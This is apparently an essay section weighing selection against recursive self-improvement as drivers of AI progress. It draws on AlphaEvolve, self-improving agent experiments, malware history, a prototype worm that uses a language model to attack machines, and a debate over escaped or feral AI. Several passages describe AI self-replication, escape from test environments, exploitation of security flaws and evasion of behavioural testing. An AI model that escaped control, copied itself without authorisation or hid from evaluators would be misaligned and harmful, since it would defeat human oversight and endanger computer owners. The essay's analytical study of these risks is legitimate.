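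### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs rather than its own code, but some of those programs help train the models it runs on. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve* that a user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. In each round, the system takes a program from its database and shows it to a Gemini model along with earlier successful programs and their scores. The model proposes edits, the scoring function tests the edited program, and the system stores it in the database with its score. A small, fast model proposes many edits, and a larger one proposes fewer but better ones.

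*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as a loop that mimics natural selection, in which the language model mutates programs and the user's evaluator is the "fitness function". This is clearly breeder selection rather than blind selection. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts in the breeder's role spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

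Training Gemini involves multiplying very large tables of numbers. Computers split each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the hardware and the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing block sizes that made this operation 23% faster on average than the engineers' rule did, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Finding the rule took days instead of the months engineers had needed. AlphaEvolve also wrote a program for assigning jobs to machines that keeps 0.7% of Google's computing capacity from sitting idle.

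Gemini thus helped to shorten its own training, which completes a loop of the kind Good imagined. But halving the training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%, and shorter training leads to a more capable model only if the company uses the saved computing time for more training or more experiments. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that the feedback loops for improving the next version of AlphaEvolve take months.

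A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It had also taken two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had previously taken people months. These results show that AlphaEvolve can shorten individual optimization jobs, but new chips often take years to design. The results don't show that each version of AlphaEvolve improves its successor by more than the last version did, and they don't measure how much such tools speed up a whole company's research.

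### Systems that can revise their improvers

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) concludes that no deployed system has convincingly achieved what the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy calls strong self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. Several successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine are designed to get closer to this by changing parts that the original kept fixed.

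The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the search chooses parents, guiding evolution by the productivity of a whole *clade*, meaning an agent and its descendants (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). This applies Harris's lineage exponent in practice, because an agent's own score can poorly predict how good its descendants will be. But the system has to estimate a lineage's potential from the descendants produced so far, and those depend on where the system has searched.

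Hyperagents goes further by letting the system edit the code that generates new agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with performance gains in several domains. Hyperagents also measures the improver separately by freezing it, giving it a standard starting agent and a fixed number of attempts, and recording how much better the best resulting agent performs than the starting one. The roadmap points out that even with the same number of attempts, one improver may use far more computing power than another.

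Autoresearch, created by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a simpler loop. It repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short trial and checks the result against a fixed measure, such as how well the trained model predicts text. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other projects that optimize a narrow target. In one of these, agents run by the company Prime Intellect searched for faster ways to train a small model and beat the human baseline. In Autoresearch, a person sets the target, and a different model from the one being trained proposes the changes. Improving the small model therefore doesn't improve the next proposal, so nothing in the basic design would make later discoveries come faster.

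AIDE², from the company Weco, applies a similar loop to a research agent. An outer program rewrites the agent's tools and instructions, tests the changes on separate benchmarks and keeps those that score better. The outer program stayed fixed during the main run, so the gains in that run were in the agent's performance on research tasks. Weco then tested whether an agent produced by this loop was also better at improving research agents. It put the new agent in place of the original outer program and compared the two, making three runs of 50 steps with each from the same starting point. The final scores were about 0.780 and 0.782, too close to show whether the new agent was better at improving research agents.

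MetaRSI-v1 had a more positive result, in which a better improver produced larger later gains. The system can update its data, harness and model, and can revise its improver, the policies that decide on those updates. Two versions started from the same system with matched budgets. In the next term, the version with a revised improver gained 7.2 points and the version with the original improver gained 4.9. Over five terms, the totals were 26.2 and 20.7 points.

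This is the most direct evidence for the self-improvement account among these experiments, but it doesn't show acceleration, because in both versions each term tended to add less than the one before. The matched budgets also left out the resources used to revise the improver, which the experiment counted separately. An improver that takes more resources to upgrade than it later saves would slow progress. However, shrinking gains on a test with a maximum score don't prove that ability grows more slowly. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of errors, just as going from 50% to 75% does.

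### Research without an automatic test

All these systems work on problems where a computer can score each attempt. Much of AI research is different, because researchers have to decide which question to pursue and what evidence would answer it. To test AI on such work, Kirgis and colleagues developed the *shadow evaluation*. They give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the findings. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

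The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data the model was meant for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for GPUs and full access to the web.

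The authors rejected both results, giving one a 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing faulty GPU setups and writing complete papers. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. In the other study, the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. The grader Viet Nguyen called that conclusion "a huge leap".

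Feedback from AI reviewers didn't fix either project. The reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later criticized, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, though both had spent less than half of their model budget. They also forgot or ignored instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

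The Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress when it could build only on its latest version, and these agents got stuck in a similar way. They could return to an earlier idea or start a fresh copy of themselves without the failed approach in its memory, but rarely did. An archive might help, but it would still need a reliable way to judge unfinished research, which is harder to provide than a coding test. The AI reviewers might have provided that judgment, since the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But with only two bad papers, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether that reviewer recognized quality or would have rejected any paper.

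They also used AI to revise the improver itself. After the pilot runs, they asked Claude Fable 5 to change the harness so that the same failures would not recur. It made broad changes based on a single run, and none seemed to fix the main problems. Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine do something similar, but they have a benchmark to separate good changes from bad ones. Anthropic had also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have contributed to the poor results.

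The sample is very small, with only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots. One of the five runs repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and failed in most of the same ways, so the problems were not limited to one model. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. Bias probably doesn't explain the low scores, since the AI reviewer found many of the same faults.

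The result applies to AI models from mid-2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5. Stronger models may do better, because more reasoning had already improved the agents' literature reviews and writing between the pilots and the main runs. The weakness also may not matter much if AI companies can make most of their progress by optimizing measurable targets, since AI could then speed up their research without being able to write a good paper by itself.

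### Selection or directed change

Every system that made clear progress produced variants and used tests chosen by people to decide which to keep. This supports the selection account's claim that improvement needs something outside the system to reward it. AlphaEvolve did worse on both of Novikov and colleagues' comparison problems when every proposal started from the original program instead of from earlier successes. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite studies in which language models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse when they had no outside feedback.

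Even systems that revise their own tests need an outside reference. According to the roadmap, the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators evolve along with its agents, but uses known correct answers to decide when a new evaluator can replace an old one. Without those answers, agents and evaluators could come to agree with each other while both get worse.

One piece of evidence for directed change is that the variants are very different from random mutations. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads the record of a failure, works out a likely cause and proposes a fix. The quality of the proposals matters too. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of proposals from small language models and didn't benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it did worse on matrix multiplication when it had only a small model. It also gives its models more information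 and lets them change more code, so better models don't fully explain the difference between the two systems. Still, if selection accounted for nearly all of the gains, using a weaker model should have hurt AlphaEvolve's results much less.

Using larger models did not clearly help in Core War, perhaps because their training data included little of its programming language. Foresight gives an engineer an advantage over mutation only when the engineer knows something about the problem.

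The comparison within the Darwin Gödel Machine is more informative because every version faced the same benchmark for the same number of rounds. Although the selection pressure was equal, final scores on SWE-bench ranged from 23% to 50%. The versions differed in which agent wrote the changes and which earlier agents the system could build on. The spread in scores contradicts the selection account's prediction that the rate of gain tracks the strength of the pressure, although a test was necessary in every version.

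The self-improvement account predicts that gains will speed up even when outside pressure stays the same, and these experiments held that pressure steady enough to look for a speedup. MetaRSI-v1 came closest, but its gains shrank. For now, the evidence supports a modest form of recursion, in which a better improver adds to later gains but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding them. However, most of these systems left the underlying model unchanged, and a loop that also trained stronger models might behave differently.

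Selection by a benchmark is disputed evidence for the selection account, because the people who choose the benchmark are designers too. A benchmark also stays the same after an agent learns to pass it, so these experiments can't show what happens when the source of the selection pressure adapts as well.

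## Malware as a test of the selection account

*Malware* is software that people write to damage or take control of computers or to steal from their owners. Much of it copies itself from one computer to another, and since the 1980s defenders have removed the copies they could recognize. Antivirus companies change their tests when malware gets past them, whereas a benchmark stays the same. Programs that copy themselves, differ and survive at different rates undergo selection, so malware is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how selection affects software. If pressure from an adapting adversary were enough to raise intelligence, malware should have become more intelligent.

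### Why some expected malware to evolve

Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami (2011) argue in *Darwin Inside the Machines*, first presented in 2008, that malware could evolve new functions without human help. Viruses already copied themselves, and security software removed some copies and missed others, but the programs lacked the variation in behavior that evolution also requires. Iliopoulos and colleagues suggest that malware could pick up working code from other software instead of changing its own instructions at random. Some of the resulting programs would happen to resemble harmless ones, and those would spread.

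They expected this to be fast. They thought malware could go through about 31,500 generations within weeks, the number bacteria in one long experiment took to evolve the ability to feed on citrate. That would require about one generation a minute for 22 days. But an outbreak may not last for so many generations. If the number of infected machines doubles each generation, it goes from one to a billion in 30 generations, leaving few left to infect. A longer run is possible only if owners keep cleaning their machines and the malware keeps reinfecting them.

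Another argument combines selection with self-improvement. Suppose a program learned to write attacks by trial and error, much as AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself. Every computer it infected would give it more computing power to run further trials. The program would be improving its method of finding attacks, so it could continue even after defenders fixed a particular flaw. Even without general intelligence, it might eventually find flaws faster than people could repair them.

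This works only if partial success earns a reward. Suppose the program has to find an unknown text of 100 characters, with 95 possibilities for each. With feedback on every character, it needs at most 9,500 attempts. With feedback only on pairs of characters, it may need about 450,000. With feedback only on the whole text, it may need a number of attempts that is 198 digits long. In the Avida experiments, the hardest function likewise evolved only when simpler ones also earned a reward. An attack on a computer may give some signs of progress before it succeeds, but it is unclear whether they are frequent enough to guide such a search.

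In *On the cusp of evolutionary change*, Cosoi (2013), of the antivirus company Bitdefender, doubted that the race between malware and antivirus software had to lead in any particular direction. Cosoi compared viruses to parasites, antivirus programs to helpful guests, and operating systems to the hosts of both. Each party can adapt to its current rival in ways that are otherwise useless or harmful. Users put up with some infections, and with antivirus software that slows their computers, because a fully secure operating system would burden them more. Cosoi expected long periods of balance broken by short bursts of change, and thought that cloud computing and wider use of encryption might soon cause one.

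### What happened instead

*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compiles the dates when 8,530 malware families and major variants first appeared between 1986 and 2013. In the first decade, most were *viruses*, which attach themselves to files or disks and spread when people share them. Macro viruses, which spread through small programs inside Microsoft Office documents, began to multiply rapidly in 1996. *Worms*, which spread across networks without anyone having to open a file, became a large share of new malware from 1998.

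Each kind of malware exploited an opportunity that new technology had created, and declined when that opportunity disappeared. Many early viruses depended on floppy disks, which people stopped using. Macro viruses had almost vanished by 2006, after Microsoft made Office ask users before running macros and antivirus programs got better at detecting the viruses. Large worm outbreaks became rare after 2008 as software companies fixed the flaws that worms had used.

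Within each kind, much of the change was in appearance. Early antivirus software recognized malware by its *signature*, a stretch of code found in every copy. Virus authors responded with programs that rewrite or encrypt their code differently in each copy without changing what it does. Smith compares this to silent mutations in biology, which change a gene without affecting the organism, and adds that "all new variants so far found have been human designed". Iliopoulos and colleagues had said much the same about the more than 700,000 malicious programs that appeared in 2007.

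Some changes to malware arose by accident and survived. Random damage to a virus called CIH produced a version that most scanners missed, and a fault in Microsoft Word created thousands of corrupted macro viruses, some of which could still spread. These are cases of blind selection on software, but the damage only made the programs harder to recognize. The closest thing to a new ability was that of a virus that infected a worm and then spread wherever the worm went.

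By 2013, the most successful malware didn't copy itself. *Trojans*, which typically pose as harmless software so that people will install them, made up 87% of the infections that the security company Symantec detected. Viruses made up 9% and worms 4%. Criminals decide which trojans to distribute and which to develop further, so selection on malware had come to resemble breeder selection.

### Why the pressure did not produce intelligence

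Iliopoulos and colleagues blame the fragility of machine code. They say evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are harmless, because a program can then accumulate changes until a useful combination appears. By their account, machine code on ordinary PCs tolerates changes to only a fraction of a percent of the code.

Later evidence makes software look sturdier. Schulte, Fry and Fast (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, made random changes to the code of 22 programs and found that over 30% of the changes left a program able to pass its tests. Some of the altered programs lacked hidden bugs that the originals had. The true share of harmless changes may be lower, since tests can miss damage, and a harmless change adds no new function by itself. But fragility alone probably doesn't explain why malware failed to evolve. *Taking the redpill* (2011), which describes an experiment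 in evolving PC programs, suggests that malware could in theory evolve new ways of spreading, since antivirus scanners keep it under constant selection. Three years later, Smith knew of no malware that had done so.

A better explanation is that selection rewarded spreading and hiding, which did not require intelligence. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, estimates that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. The worm sent out copies as fast as each machine's connection allowed, so a worm twice as long would have spread at roughly half the speed. Extra code would have helped the worm spread only if it more than made up for that loss. Selection also shortened the self-copying programs in Tierra, because shorter programs could be copied faster.

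Criminals can also do well with very simple programs. *Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (2026) estimates that the malware it examined took one person between about half an hour and two and a half months of work (0.003 to 2.53 person-months). Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *MASCOT*, found programs that reused malicious code from 2009 without renaming it, and more than seventy antivirus engines failed to detect them. When defences miss such simple copying, cleverer malware has little advantage.

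The hardware requirements of intelligence explain less about this history, because for most of the period there were no capable language models of any size for malware to carry. They matter more now, since malware with a larger model may be able to break into more machines, but fewer machines can run it. However, these requirements are falling. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on experiments by Anthropic's red team, which looks for dangers by simulating attacks. The experiments showed that cheap TV boxes can run capable models, and the team warned that small models may soon be able to spread between poorly secured devices on their own.

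The history therefore fits the selection account's basic logic, in which programs acquire the traits that lead to more copies, but it counts against the stronger claim that a long arms race tends to produce intelligence. The race lasted for decades, but until recently a smarter program would rarely have left more copies than a small or well-hidden one.

### Programs or their authors

Malware became more complex during the race. *The MalSource Dataset* (Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero, 2018) analysed the source code of 456 samples from 1975 to 2016. Until the mid-1990s, viruses rarely had more than 1,000 lines. Many samples from 2007 onward had tens of thousands, and SpyNet, from 2014, had almost 180,000.

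Calleja and colleagues describe the growth in program size as nearly tenfold per decade, but the trend they fitted to the number of lines is 11% a year, or slightly less than threefold per decade. The higher figure describes the largest programs better than the general trend. They also estimate that a typical sample took one person about one month of work in the 1990s and 10 to 20 months in the mid-2000s. They calculated these estimates from program length, so they aren't separate evidence of growth.

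People developed this malware, increasingly in teams, and borrowed from one another. Li and colleagues collected 6,032 samples and traced pieces of code that malware writers had passed on for more than two decades. The writers also copied mistakes. One programming error appears in 13 of the 20 samples that reuse the most code from the Mydoom worm, but in only 7% of all the samples written in the same languages. This inheritance resembles cumulative culture, and the programs changed because the people writing them learned.

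Defenders learned too. They began with lists of known signatures, added general rules for spotting suspicious code, and later watched how programs behaved. The arms race may therefore have increased the ability of the people and companies on both sides more than that of the programs.

Even this is uncertain, because ordinary software also grew larger over these decades without an adversary. Li and colleagues find that malware has followed mainstream software engineering. Their samples average 5,721 lines, compared with 6,567 in the samples of Calleja and colleagues. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to ready-made packages and to moving work onto cloud servers. Better programming tools may therefore explain much of the earlier growth. Both collections depend on code that someone published or leaked, so they may miss the most advanced malware.

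### A worm that uses a language model

A traditional worm carries a fixed set of attacks, and defenders can stop it by patching the flaws those attacks exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a prototype worm that devises a separate attack for each machine. It uses an *open-weight* language model, which anyone can download and run. The worm can run the model on computers it has taken over, so no AI company can stop it by cutting off access. The researchers tested it only in an isolated virtual network and withheld details that would help someone rebuild it.

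The network had 33 machines, and the worm ran 15 times for seven days each. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. Single attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded 44% of the time. In *Import AI 467*, Clark multiplies the success rates for finding a weakness, exploiting it and copying the worm, and estimates that about 37% of complete attacks succeed. Two independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once on about 60% of machines, close to the 61.8% the worm reached by retrying.

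In two thirds of its failed attempts to exploit a weakness, this worm had identified the weakness and chosen a suitable method but made mistakes in carrying it out, such as writing faulty code. With a model that was better at programming, it would probably have spread further, so selection among worms of this kind could favour intelligence, unlike selection among worms like Slammer. But relying on a model made the worm slow. It needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target and took about five days to reach half of this small network.

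The experiment doesn't show that the worm could spread as well on a real network. The researchers had put at least one weakness in every machine, no machine had antivirus software or an active firewall, and all the machines could reach each other.

The experiment also doesn't show malware evolving intelligence. The worm used an existing model that stayed the same throughout. It could edit its own code, but the experiment measured how far it spread, not whether later copies became better attackers. No run went beyond seven generations of copies. The worm exploited three weaknesses that became public only after its model was trained, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. It learned of them from published descriptions, so people had supplied the new knowledge.

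The model's ability came from an AI laboratory, and later models will be more capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months. For slightly older models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card take longer to match the best models, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that they do so within a year.

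Malware could therefore become much more intelligent over the next few years without evolving, because attackers can switch to better open models as they are released. Such gains would be evidence about what drives progress in AI laboratories, but would provide little evidence about selection on malware.

### Stalemate and resistance

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses the history of malware to argue that AI systems that copy themselves in the wild would be a manageable problem. He points out that hackers and defenders have fought for decades without either side winning permanently. A new virus spreads for a while, but defenders catch up long before it has infected every computer. Likewise, parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, and predators rarely kill all their prey. Boudry expects a similar contest with escaped AI, with well-behaved AI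 systems helping to hunt down the others.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give a reason to worry about such a contest. A defence that removes most copies leaves behind those that are best at evading it, just as widespread use of antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies of a program, and 1,000 of them belong to a resistant variant. Each scan removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the resistant ones:

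| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scanning | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one scan | 9,990 | 500 | 5% |
| After two scans | 100 | 250 | 71% |

Only 350 copies remain after the scans, but most of them are resistant. If they multiply again, the same scanner will do much worse.

Boudry accepts this argument and agrees that escaped AI would probably be very hard to eliminate, but denies that this would be a catastrophe. The reply from Müller and colleagues supports the claim that such systems would persist, but it doesn't show that they would become more intelligent. Bacteria resist antibiotics without thinking, and computer viruses evaded scanners by scrambling their code. Imperfect control selects for intelligence only if simpler ways of evading it no longer work.

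The stalemate is also weaker evidence than it seems. People wrote both the attacks and the defences, so neither side could improve much faster than people learn. The stalemate therefore can't show what would happen if one side improved itself at an increasing rate. Boudry says only a fast takeoff would make escaped AI a threat to human existence, and considers such a takeoff implausible because other evolutionary contests have not gone that way. But the parties in most of those contests could not redesign themselves. Boudry mentions one exception, that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but replies that escaped AI would face other AI and not "large and dumb animals". This is reassuring only as long as the defenders' AI is about as capable as the attackers'.

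A stalemate can also be expensive. Guan and colleagues note that the NotPetya malware caused more than $10 billion in damage in 2017, even though defenders eventually contained it.

### What takeoff through malware would require

To cause an intelligence explosion, malware would have to use hijacked computers to improve itself as well as to spread. Each improvement would have to gain it enough extra computing power to make the next one. Malware has an advantage over most self-improving systems that researchers have tested, because people don't need to choose a benchmark for it. The test is whether a copy runs on a new machine. Observers of such a takeoff would see attacks improve faster and faster and use abilities that no available model has. Without those new abilities, the malware might only be using a better model from a laboratory.

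Selection could work against this process, because computing power spent on research isn't available for spreading. Suppose one worm only spreads, and multiplies tenfold every month. Another spends half its computing power on research and multiplies fivefold a month for three months, after which its discoveries let it multiply twentyfold a month. After three months, the first worm has 1,000 copies and the second has 125. The second catches up at six months, when each has a million. The second worm is better by Harris's measure of long-term success, but it pulls ahead only if the outbreak lasts longer than six months. If defenders stop both worms earlier, or the worms run out of machines to infect, selection favours the one that did no research.

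Computing power is another limit. One reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that training advanced models takes so much computing power that a program could hardly steal enough unnoticed. Many small devices with slow connections would also be a poor substitute for a data centre. A worm could instead improve only the harness around its model, which takes much less computing power. The Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains that way, but the gains showed no sign of speeding up.

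Defenders can also use AI. Clark expects the internet to become an ecology of attacking and defending agents, in which people may need to release their own AI agents to act like white blood cells. Defenders can use the best closed models, while a worm that carries its own model needs an open one. But a better model doesn't help if fixes reach users too slowly. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received them, for roughly $1,000 each.

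The easiest way for malware to become more intelligent would be to switch to each new open model as it came out. It would then improve as fast as those models do, and the companies that train them have far more computing power than the malware and don't have to hide it.

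## Selection and competition in the AI industry

AI companies compete for customers, who switch to the models they prefer. Developers build on designs that worked, and companies retire models that few people use. If this is selection in the biological sense, the industry is the largest current test of the idea that selection drives gains in intelligence.

### Does the industry meet the conditions for selection?

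The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions that together are enough for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI development will meet all of them:

1. Individuals vary. Companies build many AI systems, and users adapt them to different jobs.
2. Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), reuse its data and design, or imitate a rival's product.
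3. Some variants spread more than others. People adopt and copy the AI systems that serve them best, or seem to.

These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to products. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Microsoft's Internet Explorer for Google Chrome, and Chrome's design then spread to Microsoft, which built its next browser on the same underlying technology.

Hendrycks concludes that competition between companies and between militaries will favour selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. For example, a company cutting costs is more likely to keep an AI that its daily operations depend on than one it can easily switch off.

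The argument supports weaker conclusions about capability. Lewontin's conditions require that some variants spread more than others, but those variants need not be the more intelligent ones. Accuracy helps an AI spread, but so do a low price, flattery and being hard to replace. In Harris's model, selection raised deceptiveness along with capability when both brought in computing power.

### Breeding and domestication

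In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider those conditions too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, changes are small and undirected, and nobody chooses which individuals reproduce. AI development differs in all these respects. Engineers can predict some effects of a change, a new model may be a complete redesign, and companies borrow ideas from rivals as well as from their own earlier models.

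Selection is hard to detect when companies copy each other's methods. Suppose three companies of equal size have models that score 10, 12 and 14, and the two weaker companies reach 14 by copying the leader's method. The average score rises from 12 to 14, although no company has gained or lost customers. In the Price equation, the whole gain counts as transmission and none as selection. But the weaker companies may have copied the method only because they feared losing customers, so a small selection term doesn't show that competition was unimportant.

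Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated from feral populations mainly by who controls reproduction. People decide which domesticated animals breed, and a population goes feral if it escapes that control. People at OpenAI likewise decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 didn't emerge from slightly different copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so domestication can favour obedience over selfishness. But it doesn't guarantee safety, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality.

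Hendrycks expects competition to erode safety because cautious companies lose to reckless ones. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demanded it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has far more uses and engineers understand it less well.

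Boudry and Friederich dispute the prediction of selfish AI, but their argument does not rule out selection increasing capability. Breeders have produced faster horses and crops with higher yields, and AI companies can select for intelligence in the same way if customers pay for it. Boudry and Friederich also point out that an AI that redesigned itself would be directing its own evolution. So, in their terms, breeder selection and recursive self-improvement are both directed, the first by people and the second by AI.

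### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller and colleagues warned in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that AI could move from "breeder" scenarios, in which people control its reproduction, to "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they have lost that control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains that such AI could evolve faster than organisms because it could pass on learned skills and improve its offspring by design. It could also become dangerous well before it reached human intelligence, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

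Boudry answered in an essay, also published in Quillette as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a shorter commentary in PNAS. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry replied that people had chosen the benchmarks that determined which of its agents had offspring, so this was still breeding. He agreed that feral AI would be dangerous but thought current methods were not close to producing it.

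Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorized copies. They accepted that this ability had not evolved, but argued that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They added that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, regulators should act before the evidence is conclusive. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objected that such precaution causes harm of its own, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed when countries avoided nuclear power.

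Neither side disputes that companies select AI for cognitive ability. Much of this exchange is about danger, but two of the disagreements also concern how selection works in the industry.

#### Whether many selectors make an ecology

Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, object that the domestication argument assumes central control. They see AI development as more like an ecology than a farm. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, so users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which variants spread. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at hacking.

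Boudry replies that domestication has usually happened without a central plan. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced the crops and breeds of the Middle Ages. Boudry expects varied preferences to pull AI in different directions, which would make it less likely that one selfish type emerges everywhere.

Adding more breeders doesn't make selection blind, but many deliberate choices can add up to a result that nobody chose. Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a similar process, in which people changed a breed merely by keeping the animals they liked. It also matters whether anyone can withdraw a variant. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

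*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking each AI system for the parts of an evolutionary loop. An assessor would ask whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether its changes persist, what produces variation, what favors some variants over others, and whether the system can use outside resources such as cloud computers. By this test, an open-weight model that runs only when someone starts it lacks an essential part of the loop, even if many people modify it. An agent that can rent a server and install a modified copy of itself is much closer to completing the loop.

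#### Whether selecting for intelligence weakens control

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that selecting AI for cognitive ability could weaken breeders' control over it, because cognitive ability lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate doesn't come with intelligence, so someone would have to program it or blind selection would have to produce it over thousands of generations.

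The chess example shows that a system can be superhuman at one task and still be easy to control. It is less reassuring for systems that companies select for programming and persuasion, because these skills could help a system get around its controls. One reader of Boudry's later essay cited an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The reader argued that a system can do this without malice if it is skilled enough at pursuing its task. The incident is evidence that capability can weaken control without any evolved drive, but it doesn't show that selection has begun to favour systems that escape.

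Breeders can also select only on what they observe. Testers judge an AI by its behaviour because they don't understand its inner workings, an approach Müller and colleagues call "phenotypic" evaluation. Such tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will all miss the failure. At 100 million uses a day, the same model would fail about a thousand times daily.

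Boudry replies that breeders selected dogs by behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. Unlike a dog, though, a sufficiently capable AI might work out what it is being tested for. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so the argument assumes what it should explain. Their objection counts against the claim that selection creates selfishness, but it doesn't help a company detect a deceptive model that it has already trained by accident.

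### Family trees on Hugging Face

Measurements can partly address the argument over many selectors, because Hugging Face records which models developers made from which. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses data on 1.86 million models there. A model's children include *fine-tunes*, which developers make by training it further on new data, and compressed versions that run on cheaper hardware. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its 18 children had children of their own.

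To measure inheritance, Laufer and colleagues treated a model's metadata (labels for its task, licence, languages and other properties) as its DNA. Models from the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random, as expected if models inherit them. But fine-tunes of the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent.

Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child differed from its parent in a random tenth of its labels, it would share 90% of them with its parent but only about 81% with a sibling. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if developers who start from the same model tend to change it in the same ways.

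The direction of these changes was remarkably consistent:

- Licences changed in 15% of the recorded links, mostly from restrictive terms toward permissive ones, even where this may have violated the original licence.
- Tasks changed in 23% of links, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering, which runs roughly from basic language processing through text generation to classification.
- Fine-tunes supported fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly only English.
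- A child's documentation was about half as long as its parent's, and developers more often let software write it.

Thousands of developers without a common plan changed models in the same direction. At least for these traits, that counts against Boudry's expectation that varied breeders will change models in different directions. But some of the similarity may come from shared software that fills in the labels automatically, and a shift toward permissive licences is very different from a shift toward selfishness.

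The study can't show whether selection made the models more intelligent. The labels describe what a model is for, not how well it performs, and Laufer and colleagues did not compare test scores. They also had no data on closed models, which include the most capable ones, or on family links that developers didn't record. Popularity is a poor measure of ability, as the most downloaded model in their data was an explicit-image detector.

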